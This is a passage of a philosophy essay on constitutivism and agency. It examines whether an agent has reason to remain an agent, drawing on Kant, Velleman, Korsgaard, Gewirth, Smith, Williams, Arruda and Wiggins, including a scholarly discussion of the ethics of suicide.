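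Ferrero calls Tiffany's charge a very serious concern and admits that he has no ready answer. He also sees that his reply to the grudging patriot may make the problem worse. To count the alienated woman as an agent, he had to treat her bare capacity to step back from her motives as sufficient for agency, and it is hard to imagine what norms could come from that capacity. He reasonably treats the charge as separate from Enoch's objection, since Enoch was willing to assume that agency has substantial standards and questioned only their authority. Leffler thinks the two problems are more closely related. After defending constitutivists against Tiffany, he argues that a shmagent could be sophisticated enough to have practical reasons while lacking the features that constitutivists treat as essential to agency, so it would not have to be silent like Ferrero's parrot.

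### Silverstein: authority without inescapability

Silverstein thinks constitutivists should stop talking about inescapability. In his view, Ferrero and Velleman noticed that agency has a special connection with practical reasoning, but they called this connection a kind of inescapability, which brought back the false idea that we cannot leave agency. They also do not explain precisely what the connection is.

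Silverstein's own explanation is that a reason for action just is a consideration that bears in the right way on action's constitutive aim. A liquid that is H2O needs nothing more to be water, because being water consists in being H2O. Likewise, if Silverstein is right, an agent's reasons count without a further reason to be an agent, because they already have everything that being a reason requires. Enoch's argument assumes that only another norm could give a norm its authority, though according to Silverstein, Enoch acknowledges that this other kind of explanation may be possible.

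On this view, the external question fails because shmagents do not have reasons. Silverstein compares a shmagent becoming an agent to a sleeper waking up. It would be ludicrous to insist that the sleeper has a reason to wake, because she cannot do anything for a reason until she is awake. Enoch might say that shmagents have their own reasons, for "shmaction". Silverstein replies that one could just as well say that rocks perform "ractions", and nobody would need to worry about what reasons rocks have for raction.

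Enoch also argues that "Why should I be an agent rather than a shmagent?" appears to make sense, and that this is some evidence that a being can have reasons without being able to reason. Silverstein replies that the question is ambiguous. It makes sense as an agent's question about what to do, and an agent can answer it by the standards of agency. But he says it does not even appear to make sense as a question about what a non-agent has reason to do.

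Enoch had suggested that a standard of agency would undermine itself if it ever recommended that agents stop being agents. Silverstein disagrees. Suppose that all action aims at pleasure, and that actions therefore succeed or fail by that standard. People who pursue pleasure too deliberately often miss it, so the standard may well recommend that an overwrought hedonist stop deliberating and take a nap. If he has a reason to follow that advice, he has it because the standard has authority over him, so the advice can't be evidence that the standard lacks authority.

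The possibility of ceasing to be an agent therefore doesn't undermine Silverstein's version of constitutivism. But his version depends on two claims that Enoch can reject: that only beings capable of reasoning have reasons, and that being a reason consists in a relation to the constitutive aim. It also requires an aim with enough content to settle what people should do, and Tiffany doubts that the constitutive aim has enough. Silverstein regards this as a different objection and answers a version of it elsewhere.

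More recently, Hanson (2025) gives escapability a larger role. In *How to Be an Epistemic Constitutivist (Without Being a Moral Constitutivist)*, she argues that a hallmark of constitutive norms is what she calls jurisdictional escapability, which means that someone can leave a norm's jurisdiction, as a chess player does when she leaves the board. Hanson thinks that constitutivism suits norms for belief better than it suits moral norms. If she is right about the hallmark, moral norms may not be able to be both constitutive of agency and inescapable, as some constitutivists want.

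### Leffler's test

Ferrero asked which kinds of inescapability could block the question "why be an agent?" In *Constitutivism's Plight*, Leffler (2024) asks which kinds could explain why the norms of agency have force. He tests four: psychological, further factor, standpoint and plight inescapability. The psychological kind concerns motives we cannot shed, and the standpoint kind appears close to what Ferrero calls dialectical. A "further factor" account, as the label suggests, adds something else to the explanation. Leffler had described plight inescapability in his earlier paper, when interpreting Korsgaard. It means that we keep facing new situations in which we have to act, and that we cannot actively leave agency without exercising it. We remain subject to norms mainly because we always have more choices to make.

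Leffler holds that any explanation of normative force must account for four features of that force. The patient who promised to phone her brother at noon can illustrate them.

- The force of a norm does not vary with changes in desire. She still ought to phone if she stops feeling like it.
- "Ought" implies "can". She is not required to phone while she is under the anaesthetic.
- "Ought" also implies "can fail". If she were unable to break the promise, there would be no point in saying that she ought to keep it.
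- People are open to criticism when they fall short. Her brother can reasonably complain if she forgot.

Leffler finds that psychological, further factor and standpoint inescapability each fail to explain at least one of these. The psychological kind might run into trouble because, if an agent cannot help being moved by an aim, "you ought to be moved by it" seems to describe something she could not fail to do. A constitutivist could answer that she can still pursue the aim badly, but then they have to explain why she ought to pursue it well, and her inability to give up the aim does not obviously explain that.

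According to Leffler, a version of plight inescapability appears able to explain all four. This is compatible with Ferrero's view that the plight of acting doesn't help constitutivists, because the two assess it for different purposes. Ferrero rejected it because someone who must act in order to leave can still ask whether to leave. Leffler is trying to explain why norms have force for people who have choices to make. They can make those choices well or badly whether or not they will have any to make tomorrow, so it doesn't matter for his purpose that the choices stop when someone falls asleep or dies. But his explanation doesn't show that anyone has a reason to keep having choices to make.

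The explanation leads to relativism, which is roughly the view that the same norms do not have force for everyone. This is a problem for constitutivists such as Korsgaard, who hoped to show that the same moral requirements bind every agent. On Leffler's account, constitutivists must either accept relativism or give up the only one of the four explanations that passed his test.

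## Kantian and other arguments that an agent must preserve its agency

Leffler's explanation did not supply a reason for an agent to go on having choices to make. Several philosophers think she has such a reason, or at least that she may not end her agency on some of the grounds people have for ending it. Kant thought that a person who ends her life destroys something she has a duty to respect, and Velleman defends a milder version of this view. Korsgaard, Alan Gewirth and Smith start instead from what an agent must value, or would want if she functioned well. To show that she should remain an agent, each of them needs a premise that links what she does now to whether she will be an agent later.

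### Kant on destroying the subject of morality

Kant's best-known argument against suicide appears in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). A man in despair after a series of troubles considers ending his life. His maxim, the principle he would act on, is to shorten his life out of self-love when living longer threatens more trouble than it promises pleasure. Kant argues that this maxim could not be a universal law of nature. Self-love is the feeling that moves us to prolong our lives, and he thinks a nature in which the same feeling also destroyed life would contradict itself.

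Hardly anyone accepts this argument. Uleman (2016) tries to rescue it in *No King and No Torture*, but she quotes Henry Allison's remark that its failure is "one of the few truly non-contentious claims" in Kant scholarship. Even Korsgaard denies that it rules out suicide. A maxim normally fails Kant's test because it would defeat its own purpose if everyone adopted it. If everyone made false promises, for example, nobody would believe them, and making one would gain nothing. But the despairing man's plan would still work if everyone adopted it, because it does not depend on other people continuing to live.

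The appeal to nature does not obviously help. As Uleman points out, the laws of physics would hold whatever people did with their lives. Kant also cannot mean that we must always preserve our animal existence, because he thinks we should accept execution rather than give false testimony. Perhaps he means that suicide goes against nature's purpose in giving us self-love. But Kant also holds that when something in nature does not fit our account of nature's purposes, we should revise the account. If self-love sometimes leads people to end their lives, we may have been wrong about its purpose.

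Uleman proposes that the "nature" in question is a "practical nature", a community of rational beings living under moral laws they give themselves. Such a community relies on its members' commitment to free rational willing and on their ordinary hopes and fears, which laws and social norms can use to keep people to their duties when that commitment weakens. She argues that someone intent on suicide has rejected both, so if everyone adopted his maxim, nobody would have a motive to obey moral law.

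That seems too strong a description of everyone who decides to die. A person may make that decision and still pay her debts and keep her promises because she thinks she ought to. Uleman could answer that such a person is committed to morality only until a date she chooses, and that a community cannot rest on such commitments. This answer would supply the connection to the future that her argument lacks, since it implies that a moral community needs members who intend to stay. But every moral community has to outlast its members, so she would have to explain why chosen deaths threaten it in a way that other deaths do not.

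Kant's second argument in the *Groundwork* does not mention natural purposes. He holds that every rational being exists as an end in himself, and that we must regard every person, including ourselves, as an end and not merely as a means. He argues that a man who ends his life to escape a painful condition uses a person merely as a means to keeping his condition tolerable. The argument that bears most clearly on agency comes in the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), where Kant adds that to destroy the subject of morality in one's own person is "to root out the existence of morality itself from the world", as far as one can.

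1. Morality exists in the world only through beings who can recognise its demands and act on them.
2. Morality is an end in itself, and is not merely useful for something else.
3. Someone who ends her own rational agency removes morality from the world as far as she can.
4. So she gives up an end in itself for the sake of something that matters less, such as relief from her troubles.

The argument concerns agency rather than biological life. Someone who chose to become like Strawson's weather-watcher, awake but unable to act, would remove as much morality from the world as someone who died. Falling asleep removes none, because a sleeper keeps the capacity to act morally when she wakes.

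The second premise could mean only that we must never set morality aside when we act, and a person could satisfy that requirement up to and including her last action. To derive a duty to remain an agent, Kant needs a stronger claim, that we must protect the existence of moral beings. But if their existence is so important, we might also have a duty to create as many of them as possible, which few people believe. A Kantian can reply that destroying something of value is worse than failing to produce more of it. That distinction is reasonable, but it leaves open whether every way of ending one's agency shows disrespect for it.

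Kant's example of false testimony suggests that remaining an agent is not the most important thing morality asks of us. A man who accepts execution rather than testify falsely does not kill himself, but he does let the subject of morality in him perish when he could have saved it by lying. *Suicide and Homicide* (2023) goes further and defends the view that Kant's framework entails that some suicides are morally permissible, just as some homicides are.

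### Velleman on dignity

Velleman thinks Kant was right to object to some suicides, but not on the ground that they destroy something valuable. His essay *A Right of Self-Termination?* (1999) begins with a dinner he attended as he was starting a year of chemotherapy. His host, who did not know this, defended his right to live and die smoking rather than quit and merely survive. Velleman's first thought was that the man had forgotten how many other people would be affected if he got cancer. On reflection, he was more offended by the assumption that benefits and harms were the only values at stake.

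Velleman borrows an account of well-being from Stephen Darwall. On this account, what is good for a person is what it would be rational to want for her sake, out of concern for her. Her good therefore matters only if she matters. Velleman cites self-hatred as support. Someone who feels worthless after doing something shameful may stop caring whether her life goes well, because she no longer sees why it should.

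Velleman argues that a person has a value that is not a benefit to anyone, including herself. Like Kant, he calls it dignity. What is good for a person matters only because she has dignity, much as a means matters only because of its end, so he thinks it makes no sense to weigh her good against her dignity. Someone who ends her life only to gain benefits or escape harms treats herself as a good that she can exchange for others. He compares this to selling oneself into slavery, which he thinks nobody has a right to do even at a good price.

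The philosopher Frances Kamm has objected that a person in pain so bad that her whole life is focused on it could "decline the honor of being a person". Velleman replies that a person may refuse an honour, but dignity is a value in her that she can only respect or violate. He agrees that death may be permissible in such a case, but his reason is that the pain leaves her unable to choose any end except relief, and so has already undermined her rational agency. If the loss is irretrievable, ending her life may be a way of respecting what she was, just as people burn a tattered flag out of respect for it.

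On Velleman's reading, dignity requires us to respect the people who exist but does not require us to keep them in existence. He also distinguishes the moral question from the legal one. He does not think others may prevent an act just because it is wrong, and he declines to say whether the law should allow assisted suicide.

This argument depends on a separate premise about the value of persons, not on his theory that action aims at self-understanding. He never mentions that aim in the essay, and a philosopher who thought that action had no constitutive aim could accept every step. The argument also fits his later remark that reasons for acting are not reasons to continue functioning as an agent, because respect for dignity limits the grounds on which a person may end her agency but doesn't give her a general reason to prolong it.

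Velleman admits in a note that he makes a leap in assuming that we appreciate the same value in a person when we care about her as when we respect her in Kant's sense. He defends this assumption elsewhere, but much of his argument depends on it. Suppose that a woman loves her dying father and wants his suffering to end, even though his mind is still clear. She wants this for his sake, because he matters to her, and not because she thinks relief is worth more than he is. If caring about someone is a response to his dignity, her wish seems to be such a response, and it is hard to see it as an offer to trade him for something else. Velleman needs respect to limit what care may seek, and Darwall's account of well-being does not supply those limits.

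If the premise holds, it distinguishes temporary from permanent exit in a way that Ferrero's account did not. The patient who chooses a general anaesthetic gives up two hours of activity to avoid being frightened, but she does not trade herself for anything, because she will wake up. Velleman's objection would apply if she permanently gave up her rational capacities to avoid being frightened, even if her body survived.

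### Korsgaard on valuing one's own humanity

Velleman assumes that persons have dignity, but someone who doubted this would need to be given an argument for it. Korsgaard offers one in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). She argues that anyone who acts must value her own humanity, meaning her nature as a reflective being who needs reasons to act. Stern (2011), in *The Value of Humanity*, sets out one version of the argument as follows.

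1. To act, a person must treat some impulse of hers as a reason.
2. She can treat an impulse as a reason only if it fits one of her practical identities, the ways in which she identifies herself, such as being a parent or a citizen.
3. She can have an identity of that sort only if she also identifies herself as human.
4. Identifying herself as human, in the sense that gives her reasons, requires her to value being human.
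5. So every agent must value her own humanity.

To see how the third step works, suppose a man buys his daughter a toy because he is her father. If he asks why he should identify himself as a father, he cannot answer that fathers get to make their daughters happy, because that is a reason for him only if he already identifies himself as one. He might appeal to another identity, such as being a husband, but he could ask the same question about that. Korsgaard thinks the questions end when he sees that he needs *some* practical identity, because without one he would have no reasons. She thinks this need comes from his being human.

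Stern doubts that the questions have to go back so far. A loving son knows that with a different upbringing he might not have been one. But if someone suggests that he stop visiting his sick mother and become a ruthless city trader, the suggestion asks him to betray what he cares about most. He will see no reason to take it seriously, and he may never need to appeal to his humanity.

Stern therefore prefers another version of the argument, in which a person values her particular identities because they give her reasons and values to live by. She must then think it important that her life contain reasons and values, and so she must value herself as a rational agent. Stern thinks this works if we grant Korsgaard's view that nothing has value independently of us. But Kerstein (2001), in *Korsgaard's Kantian Arguments for the Value of Humanity*, argues that neither of Korsgaard's arguments succeeds.

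Even if Stern's preferred version of Korsgaard's argument succeeds, it does not show that an agent must preserve her agency. The step that might reach beyond the present act is the one about the importance of a life that contains reasons and values. A person might think it important that whatever life she has should contain them, or that she have more of such a life. Korsgaard's argument needs the second claim, but acting for a reason commits her at most to the first. Similarly, someone can think it important that her conversations be honest without wanting to have as many honest conversations as she can.

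Korsgaard's more recent account of valuing widens this gap. Critics had objected that a person could be the condition of all value without being valuable herself. In *Valuing Our Humanity* (2021), Korsgaard replies that we normally value people by treating the objects of their choices and interests as valuable. If I pursue something only because it matters to me, I show that I value myself. This answers the critics well, but it also seems to apply to someone who ends her agency because her own relief matters to her. She expresses the value she places on herself by treating her interests as worth acting on. Korsgaard might think this person's choice is wrong for some other reason, but the choice would not show that the person had failed to value herself in this sense.

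Near the end of *The Sources of Normativity*, Korsgaard also connects value with life. She takes from Aristotle the idea that a living thing has a form that enables it to maintain itself, so that its business is to go on being what it is. When an animal needs food, it feels the pain of hunger, which Korsgaard takes to be its perception of a reason to eat. She says it is almost a tautology that life is a value, and that because our human identity depends on our animal nature, we could value nothing if we did not value it.

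Unlike the argument about humanity, this one plainly concerns the future, because an animal's activities serve to keep it alive. But on Korsgaard's own theory, a human being's impulses become reasons only when she reflects on them and endorses them, and this should be true of the impulse to stay alive too. She can reply that nobody could reject her animal nature entirely and still value anything. Even if so, valuing one's animal nature does not settle what to do when staying alive conflicts with something else one values, as when a parent can save her child only by dying. Korsgaard herself says that the laws arising from our humanity need not always override those arising from our other identities, and she leaves open how to resolve such conflicts.

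Korsgaard's fourth lecture, *The origin of value and the scope of obligation*, opens by quoting Wittgenstein, who says that "if suicide is allowed then everything is allowed" but then wonders whether suicide might in itself be neither good nor evil. She then discusses normative scepticism, the view that there are no reasons. She holds that someone who denies the value of humanity must accept that they have no reason to do anything. But according to Stern, she admits that she cannot stop a determined sceptic from accepting this and abandoning agency. Calvin Baker likewise concludes that she can argue with people who value something but cannot answer a radical sceptic who values nothing.

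In 1791 Maria von Herbert, a young student of Kant's writings, wrote to him for advice after the end of a love affair. In a later letter she said that she was indifferent to nearly everything and felt superfluous, although she had no difficulty doing what morality required. Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, treats the letters as an eloquent study of depression and observes that Maria values neither other things nor herself. Her case is awkward for Korsgaard, who on Langton's reading holds that people have worth because they confer value on things by choosing them. Langton asks how someone like Maria could then have value in herself.

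Korsgaard could reply that Maria does value something, because in writing to Kant for help she treats her own distress as something that matters. That seems right, so Korsgaard's argument applies to her. But Maria would learn from it only that she already values herself when she asks for help, and she wanted to know whether there was any point in going on. Velleman offers her more. On his view, a person who feels worthless has lost sight of a value she still has, and her opinion about whether she has it carries no more weight than anyone else's. This reassurance depends on his premise about persons, which he does not derive from the fact that she acts.

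### Gewirth on necessary goods

Korsgaard cites Gewirth's *Reason and Morality* (1978) for a similar argument for taking other people's interests into account. Gewirth begins with an agent who acts for some purpose and must therefore regard that purpose as good. Whatever her purposes, she needs freedom (control over her own behaviour) and well-being (which includes life and the other conditions of successful action). He infers that she must regard both as necessary goods. He then argues that she must claim a right to them and grant the same right to every other agent.

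The first part of this argument may not cover somebody whose purpose is to stop acting. Gewirth can point out that even she needs freedom and well-being until she achieves it. The patient awaiting surgery is preparing to be unconscious, but she still needs a clear head and control over what she does to follow the surgeon's instructions. But this shows only that somebody who wants to stop acting needs freedom and well-being while she has something left to do. To show that she must value them beyond that point, Gewirth needs the premise that she will have further purposes, and a permanent exit from agency would make that premise false.

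A defender of Gewirth might answer that people's purposes change. As long as someone remains an agent, she cannot be certain that she will not form new purposes, and she would need freedom and well-being to pursue them. This gives her a serious reason to wait before making an irreversible decision, especially if she is in a crisis that may pass. But the strength of that reason depends on how likely she is to care about new things, not merely on her being an agent now.

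Deryck Beyleveld, who defended Gewirth at length in *The Dialectical Necessity of Morality* (1991), later argued with Roger Brownsword that the holder of these rights can waive them. On this interpretation, other people must not take an agent's life without her consent, but her right to life does not give her a duty to herself to stay alive. Velleman rejects a similar view of the right to life, which he attributes to Kamm. He objects that morality would then protect a person's options, and would protect the person only as one of those options. He thinks a person's options are worth protecting only because the person herself is worth protecting.

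### Smith on what a fully functioning agent wants

Smith's argument addresses the future of agency more directly. He thinks an agent's function includes both knowing the world and realizing her desires, and that what she has reason to do depends on the desires she would have if she performed this function as well as possible. In his 2013 paper and *The Magic of Constitutivism* (2015), he tries to show which desires any agent would have under that condition.

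1. An agent may have a desire that would interfere with her knowing the world if she realized it. She might want to believe that she is a gifted singer, for example, whatever the evidence.
2. To exercise both of her capacities fully, she must therefore have a stronger desire not to interfere with her own reasoning.
3. Reasoning and acting take time, so she relies on her later self to finish what she has begun.
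4. She must therefore also want not to interfere with her later exercise of her rational capacities, and want to help ensure that she has such capacities to exercise.

Smith extends an agent's concern for her own rational capacities to those of other agents, because she depends on other agents too. If he is right, an agent has reason to help ensure that rational capacities, including her own, exist and that agents exercise them in the future.

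The move from the third step to the fourth is doubtful. An agent relies on her later self only as far ahead as her plans extend. The patient needs to be rational long enough to make her decision and arrange a lift home, and she needs to be rational again after the operation because she has a life to return to. Someone whose plan ends with her permanently ceasing to be an agent also relies on her later self, but only until the plan is complete. She could reason well and carry out her intentions competently throughout.

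Smith can reply that a fully functioning agent has her capacities *robustly*. She would function well whatever she came to want and whatever circumstances she met, so she cannot tailor her capacities to a single plan. This helps explain why she should keep her mind in good order even when her present plans require little of it. But robustness concerns how well she would deal with a range of situations. A clock that would keep time in any weather is not a worse clock because its owner will stop winding it tomorrow, and robustness likewise does not obviously require an agent to keep functioning for as long as possible.

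The gap resembles one that Korsgaard describes in arguments like Gewirth's. Consistency may force me to admit that your desires are reasons for you, but it does not follow that they are reasons for me. Similarly, an agent can accept that her later self, if she has one, will need rational capacities, and still doubt that this gives her a reason to ensure that she has a later self. Smith would have to show that functioning well includes caring about having a later self, and the agent's reliance on that self to carry out her present plans is not enough to show this.

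Even if he can show this, the resulting reason would not forbid every permanent exit from agency. A fully functioning agent cares about other people's rational capacities as well as her own, so a woman who could save several strangers only by giving up her life would have the same kind of reason to save them as to stay alive. Ordinary sleep presents no such conflict, because people who go without it soon reason badly.

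## The view that reasons to continue come from what the agent cares about

Smith would have to show that every well-functioning agent cares about having a later self. Most people do care, usually because there is something they want to do or someone they want to be with, and that may be the whole explanation. On this view, the nature of agency does not settle whether a person should go on being an agent. She decides that as she would decide whether to emigrate, by considering what matters to her.

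Ferrero came close to this view in 2018. He finds no requirement that an agent secure its own continued existence whatever it wants. Such a requirement would let a constitutivist argue that an agent must keep pursuing its constitutive aim, since without that aim it would no longer exist as an agent. Whether we have reason to go on living seems to him a substantive practical question, and the answer may depend on each person's attitudes. This fits his earlier view that the answer depends on the correct theory of agency, because that theory may imply that agents should consult their attachments. For example, if Velleman is right about self-understanding, what it makes sense for a person to do depends a great deal on what she loves.

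### Categorical desires

Bernard Williams gave the view its best-known form in his essay "The Makropulos Case" (1973). He begins with an ordinary reason for thinking that death is bad. If I want something, I have some reason to resist whatever would stop me getting it, and death would stop me getting many things. But I want some of those things only on the assumption that I will be alive. A man who wants a warm coat because he expects to be cold next winter would have no use for it if he were dead by then, so wanting the coat gives him no reason to stay alive.

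A woman who is halfway through translating a long novel wants to finish it. This desire is part of what makes her want to be around next year, not merely something she wants in case she is. Williams calls desires like hers categorical. He has in mind someone who seriously asks whether to go on at all. Listing what he would want if he did go on won't help him, because those wants depend on the answer. Any desire that moves him to go on must not presuppose that he will be there.

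Williams and the constitutivists use "categorical" differently. For constitutivists, a categorical norm binds an agent whatever she wants. Williams's categorical desires give reasons only to the person who has them, so if the translator lost interest in the novel, she would also lose her reason to finish it.

Pomona College's *Williams on immortality*, a set of course notes, describes categorical desires as those that a person cannot satisfy by ceasing to exist. This correctly excludes the wish to be free of pain. But the description is too broad, because it includes the man's wish for a coat. Ceasing to exist would end his need for a coat without satisfying the wish.

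A desire that does not depend on a person's being alive may still give her no reason to survive. Someone may want an old forest to stay standing long after her death. If a trust will protect the forest whatever she does, this desire gives her no reason to live, but it would if the forest needed her help. The translator must survive to get what she wants, because she wants to finish the book herself. A categorical desire can even count against surviving, as it does for the parent who can save her child only by dying.

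Williams was writing about reasons to stay alive, and these are not always reasons to remain an agent. A grandfather may want to see his granddaughter grow up. Strawson's weather-watcher, who has thoughts and feelings but cannot act, could see that too. If seeing her grow up were all the grandfather wanted, he would have a reason to live but no reason to mind losing his agency. But most grandfathers also want to teach the child to swim and help her parents, which a weather-watcher could not do.

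### Arruda on what agency makes possible

In *Why Care about Being an Agent?* (2016), Caroline Arruda asks why we should care about being agents. She grants that the constitutivist answer, that we cannot help aiming to be agents, seems the best available, but she thinks it is incomplete even if constitutivism is true. Her own answer appeals to the other things we value and concerns full-blown agency, which she provisionally defines by the capacities for sound deliberation, autonomous action and self-control.

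1. Each of us cares about some activities, though we don't all care about the same ones.
2. Some of these activities require full-blown agency.
3. Anyone who cares about an activity must, to be consistent, care about what it requires.
4. So each of us must care about being a full-blown agent.

The translator has to weigh one version of a sentence against another, decide for herself what the book needs, and keep working through the dull chapters. Arruda thinks that if she cares about translating, she cannot consistently be indifferent to whether she can do these things.

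This gives the translator a hypothetical reason to be an agent, since it depends on her caring about translation or something else that takes full-blown agency. Korsgaard argued from the fact that a person values anything at all, but Arruda needs the person to value something that takes full-blown agency, and accepts that someone might not. She still thinks this reason can do much of what people want from a categorical one, because a nurse, a chess player and a translator may have no interests in common and yet all need the capacities on her list. She also doesn't treat agency as only a tool. Someone who loves playing in an orchestra cares about being a musician differently from how she cares about the bus to rehearsals, which is only a means of getting there.

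Arruda's argument also helps explain why a permanent loss of agency matters much more than a general anaesthetic. A patient who is working on a translation can return to it after waking up. Velleman explained the difference by appealing to the dignity of persons, but Arruda needs only the claim that two hours of unconsciousness do little damage to anything the patient cares about. Some projects can't wait, such as watching over a sick child, and then even a short sleep does harm.

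Kowalik, in *When it is Not Logically Necessary for a Necessary Condition of Value*, rejects the third step. He gives the example of someone who enjoys smoking but also wants to avoid the heart disease it causes. She cannot have the enjoyment without smoking, and her only practical way to avoid the disease is not to smoke. Valuing the enjoyment doesn't commit her to valuing smoking. Agency, too, is necessary for things we would rather avoid, such as doing something we will be ashamed of. Kowalik adds the case of someone who can preserve another person's life only by destroying her own capacity for agency. She needs that capacity to save him, but what she values requires her to lose it.

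This refutes the third step if caring about something means judging that, all things considered, it would be worse to lack it, which is roughly how Arruda explains caring. The argument can survive if Arruda claims only that caring gives a person a reason that other considerations could outweigh. The smoker's enjoyment is a reason to smoke, but her health is a stronger reason not to. Likewise, the translator's love of her work gives her a reason to remain an agent, though not necessarily a decisive one. Kowalik allows that a person may rationally value agency for the sake of what she does with it, and denies only that logic compels her to. A defender of the attachment view can accept this, because she never thought logic would settle the question.

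The reason also lasts only as long as the activities do. If the translator cared about nothing except this one novel, her reason to be an agent would end when she delivered the manuscript. People rarely care about only one project, though. Friendship and bringing up children have no set end, and someone who loves translating usually wants another book. So Arruda can explain why most people's reasons extend far beyond their present plans, which Smith tried to explain by how well an agent functions. But her explanation depends on facts about human lives that could have been different.

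### The package reply

A hypothetical reason may seem too easy to escape, since a person could lose it by ceasing to care. Ferrero finds an answer in Michael Bratman's theory of planning, and an earlier version of that answer in a 1997 paper by Peter Railton. Bratman observes that people decide in advance what they will do and fit their later decisions around it, which works only if they keep their plans consistent and take the steps the plans require. He argues that the same capacity lets two people act together, and lets one person govern her own life over the years instead of following each impulse.

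Suppose a man says he sees no reason to keep his plans consistent. He has agreed to help his sister move house on Saturday and to go walking with a friend the same day. If he gives up the norm of consistency, neither of them can count on him for Saturday, and he cannot count on himself. According to Bratman, he cannot reject this norm alone, even if he wants to keep everything else. He has to give up planning, shared action and self-government along with it, or keep them all.

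Bratman holds that the norms of planning have authority only for those with a prior reason to govern themselves, so he does not claim that this makes the rule categorical. Ferrero argues that refusing would now mean giving up so much that few people will worry about this condition. Only the most radical sceptics can still refuse, and the more they would have to give up, the fewer of them there will be.

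The reply persuades most people because they already want something in the package, but it gives no reason to someone who wants none of it. Bratman does not say that planning agency is the only kind of agency, so someone who refused the package could still act. He might resemble Frankfurt's wanton and do whatever he most wanted at the time. Telling him that he will never again make plans with a friend gives him no reason to reconsider unless he would miss doing so.

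In his 2019 paper, Ferrero describes the appeal to constitutive standards in general as transmitting authority that comes from somewhere else. The package reply fits this description. If the man has reason to want a life with his sister and his friends, he also has reason to keep the capacities that life requires, and the second reason gets its strength from the first.

Even for those who want the package, the reply better explains why they should want to remain planners than why they should carry out any particular plan. Nobody stops being a planner by double-booking one Saturday, so the man could break his word to his friend this once and still have every good thing that planning makes possible. Lindeman (2017) makes a related criticism of constitutivists who think that a thing must meet some minimum standard to belong to its kind at all. She objects that, on this view, a norm has force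 for very defective members of a kind because they are threatened with non-existence, when the force should come from the norm itself. Her target is not Bratman, but the package reply faces a similar objection. The man ought to keep his word because his friend is expecting him, and it would be odd if the wrong in breaking it were that he endangered his own future as a planner.

### Wiggins on opting out

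Williams and Arruda both look for something that gives a person reason to go on, but David Wiggins thinks she needs a reason only to stop. In a passage from "The Concern to Survive" (1979), which Ferrero quotes, Wiggins asks what is so good about his own mental life continuing. He thinks our concern to continue is instinctive, and as irreducible as our commitment to provide for our own future. He doesn't quite accept that the value of continuing depends on what kind of person he is and what kind of life he has.

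A woman who gets up in the morning without asking why she should go on living has not overlooked anything. For Williams, someone who does ask has no answer until some desire supplies one, whereas for Wiggins they already have an answer, which holds unless they find a good reason to change it.

Wiggins can claim that continuing does not need a justification, and Enoch's grudging patriot doesn't count against that. The patriot's feelings are also instinctive, and having them does not show that he ought to have them. This would be a serious objection to the stronger claim that the instinct gives us a reason to continue, but Wiggins need not make that claim.

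One possible reason for the presumption in favor of continuing, apart from the instinct, is that someone who continues can reconsider later, whereas someone who has permanently ceased to be an agent cannot. A person may misjudge her prospects either way, but she can correct the mistake only if she has continued. This supports a presumption against permanent exits but not against naps, for which being tired is reason enough. It doesn't show that the presumption always holds, or how strong a reason must be to override it.

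### An agent with no categorical desires

Williams took his title from a play by Karel Čapek, first performed in 1922. Its heroine, Elina Makropulos, has taken an elixir that keeps her at the age of 42. Three hundred years later, everything bores her and she no longer wants to go on. Williams argues that anyone who lived forever would end up like this. Whether or not he is right, defenders of the attachment view have to say whether an agent who no longer has any categorical desires has reason to continue.

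*Williams on immortality* says that if all our wants were satisfied, we would have no reason to continue living. But having no reason to continue is different from having a reason to stop. Against Professional Philosophy's *Morality and the Human Condition* (2020) distinguishes Elina's loss of her positive categorical desires from her having a negative one, the desire to be dead, and says the negative desire gives her a reason to die. The essay moves quickly from the loss to the new desire, though neither implies the other. It is also doubtful that wanting to die is by itself a good reason to die. Velleman would deny that it is. People often wish to die when they are ill or in a crisis, and lose the wish afterwards.

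Elina is miserable, which makes it hard to tell how much of her case depends on her lack of categorical desires. A better test is a contented retired clerk who likes his lunch hot and his chair near the window, but wants these things only because he expects to be alive, and has nothing he wants to live for. He still walks to the shop, pays what he owes and considers whether it will rain. He is an agent, and the standards of agency bind him as they bind anyone, so being an agent does not guarantee having a categorical desire.

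If reasons to continue come only from categorical desires, the clerk has no reason to continue. The attachment view gives him no reason to stop or do anything different either, and if Wiggins is right, he doesn't need a reason to carry on having lunch by the window.

The clerk may also have reasons *not to die* that are not reasons to live. He might have promised to look after a neighbour's dog, or his death might grieve his sister. *Reasons to Live versus Reasons Not to Die* (2011) discusses Steven Luper-Foy's remark that anyone with a reason to live also has a reason not to die. The remark can seem trivially true, but the paper points out that many philosophers disagree. Epicureans, for example, can agree that life offers good things yet hold that death is nothing to fear, because nobody is left to miss those things. The clerk's promise raises doubts about the reverse claim, that anyone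 with a reason not to die has a reason to live, because it counts against his dying without giving him anything to look forward to.

Someone convinced that every person has a reason to live will treat the clerk as a counterexample to the attachment view. She might say that music and friendship are worth living for, and that they give him a reason to live even though he does not care about them. The disagreement is then about whether a good thing can give a person a reason when he does not care about it and would not come to care about it however well he understood it. Those who think it can should reject the attachment view. But their argument relies on the value of music and friendship, so it does not support the claim that the clerk's agency gives him the reason. A constitutivist who hoped to find a reason to continue in the nature of agency cannot use the clerk as an objection to the attachment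 view, because such a case is what one should expect if the arguments of Korsgaard, Gewirth and Smith fall short.

The view is harder to accept when someone has lost her attachments through illness. Depression can make a person indifferent to things she loved a month earlier, and her interest often returns with treatment or time. An account that counted only her present desires would imply that her reasons to live had gone too. Smith's account avoids this implication because it is based on what she would want if she were functioning well. Arruda's can avoid it too, if it includes what a person cares about over a lifetime and not only this week. On either approach, her present indifference is poor evidence about her reasons.

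Elina might still have no reason of this kind, since her boredom comes from three centuries of experience and may not be an illness. The view also has least to offer the people who most want an answer. Maria von Herbert wrote to Kant that she was indifferent to nearly everything. Velleman could tell her that she mattered whether or not she cared about anything. Someone who relied on the attachment view alone could tell her that she had cared about things before and would probably do so again. That is a prediction, though a well-founded one for most people who feel as she did.

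## Whether an agent can ask if it should be one, and act on the answer no

An agent who is deciding whether to remain one has to judge agency by agency's own standards, so the answer may seem biased in its favour. If the answer is no, there is a further difficulty, because only agents act on answers. Ferrero argued in 2009 that the apparent bias is an illusion, but that acting on a no might involve a genuine paradox.

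### The charge of circularity

One worry is that an agent who asks whether she should be an agent has already assumed that she should. Ferrero replies that she assumes it only provisionally. Similarly, a tenant can go on living in her flat while she decides whether to renew the lease, without committing herself to renewing it.

The more serious worry concerns the criteria the agent uses to answer the question, which come from the nature of agency. If they are valid only for those who have reason to be agents, she cannot rely on them until she knows that she has such a reason, but she can find that out only by relying on them.

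According to Ferrero, this looks like a circle only because it runs together three questions.

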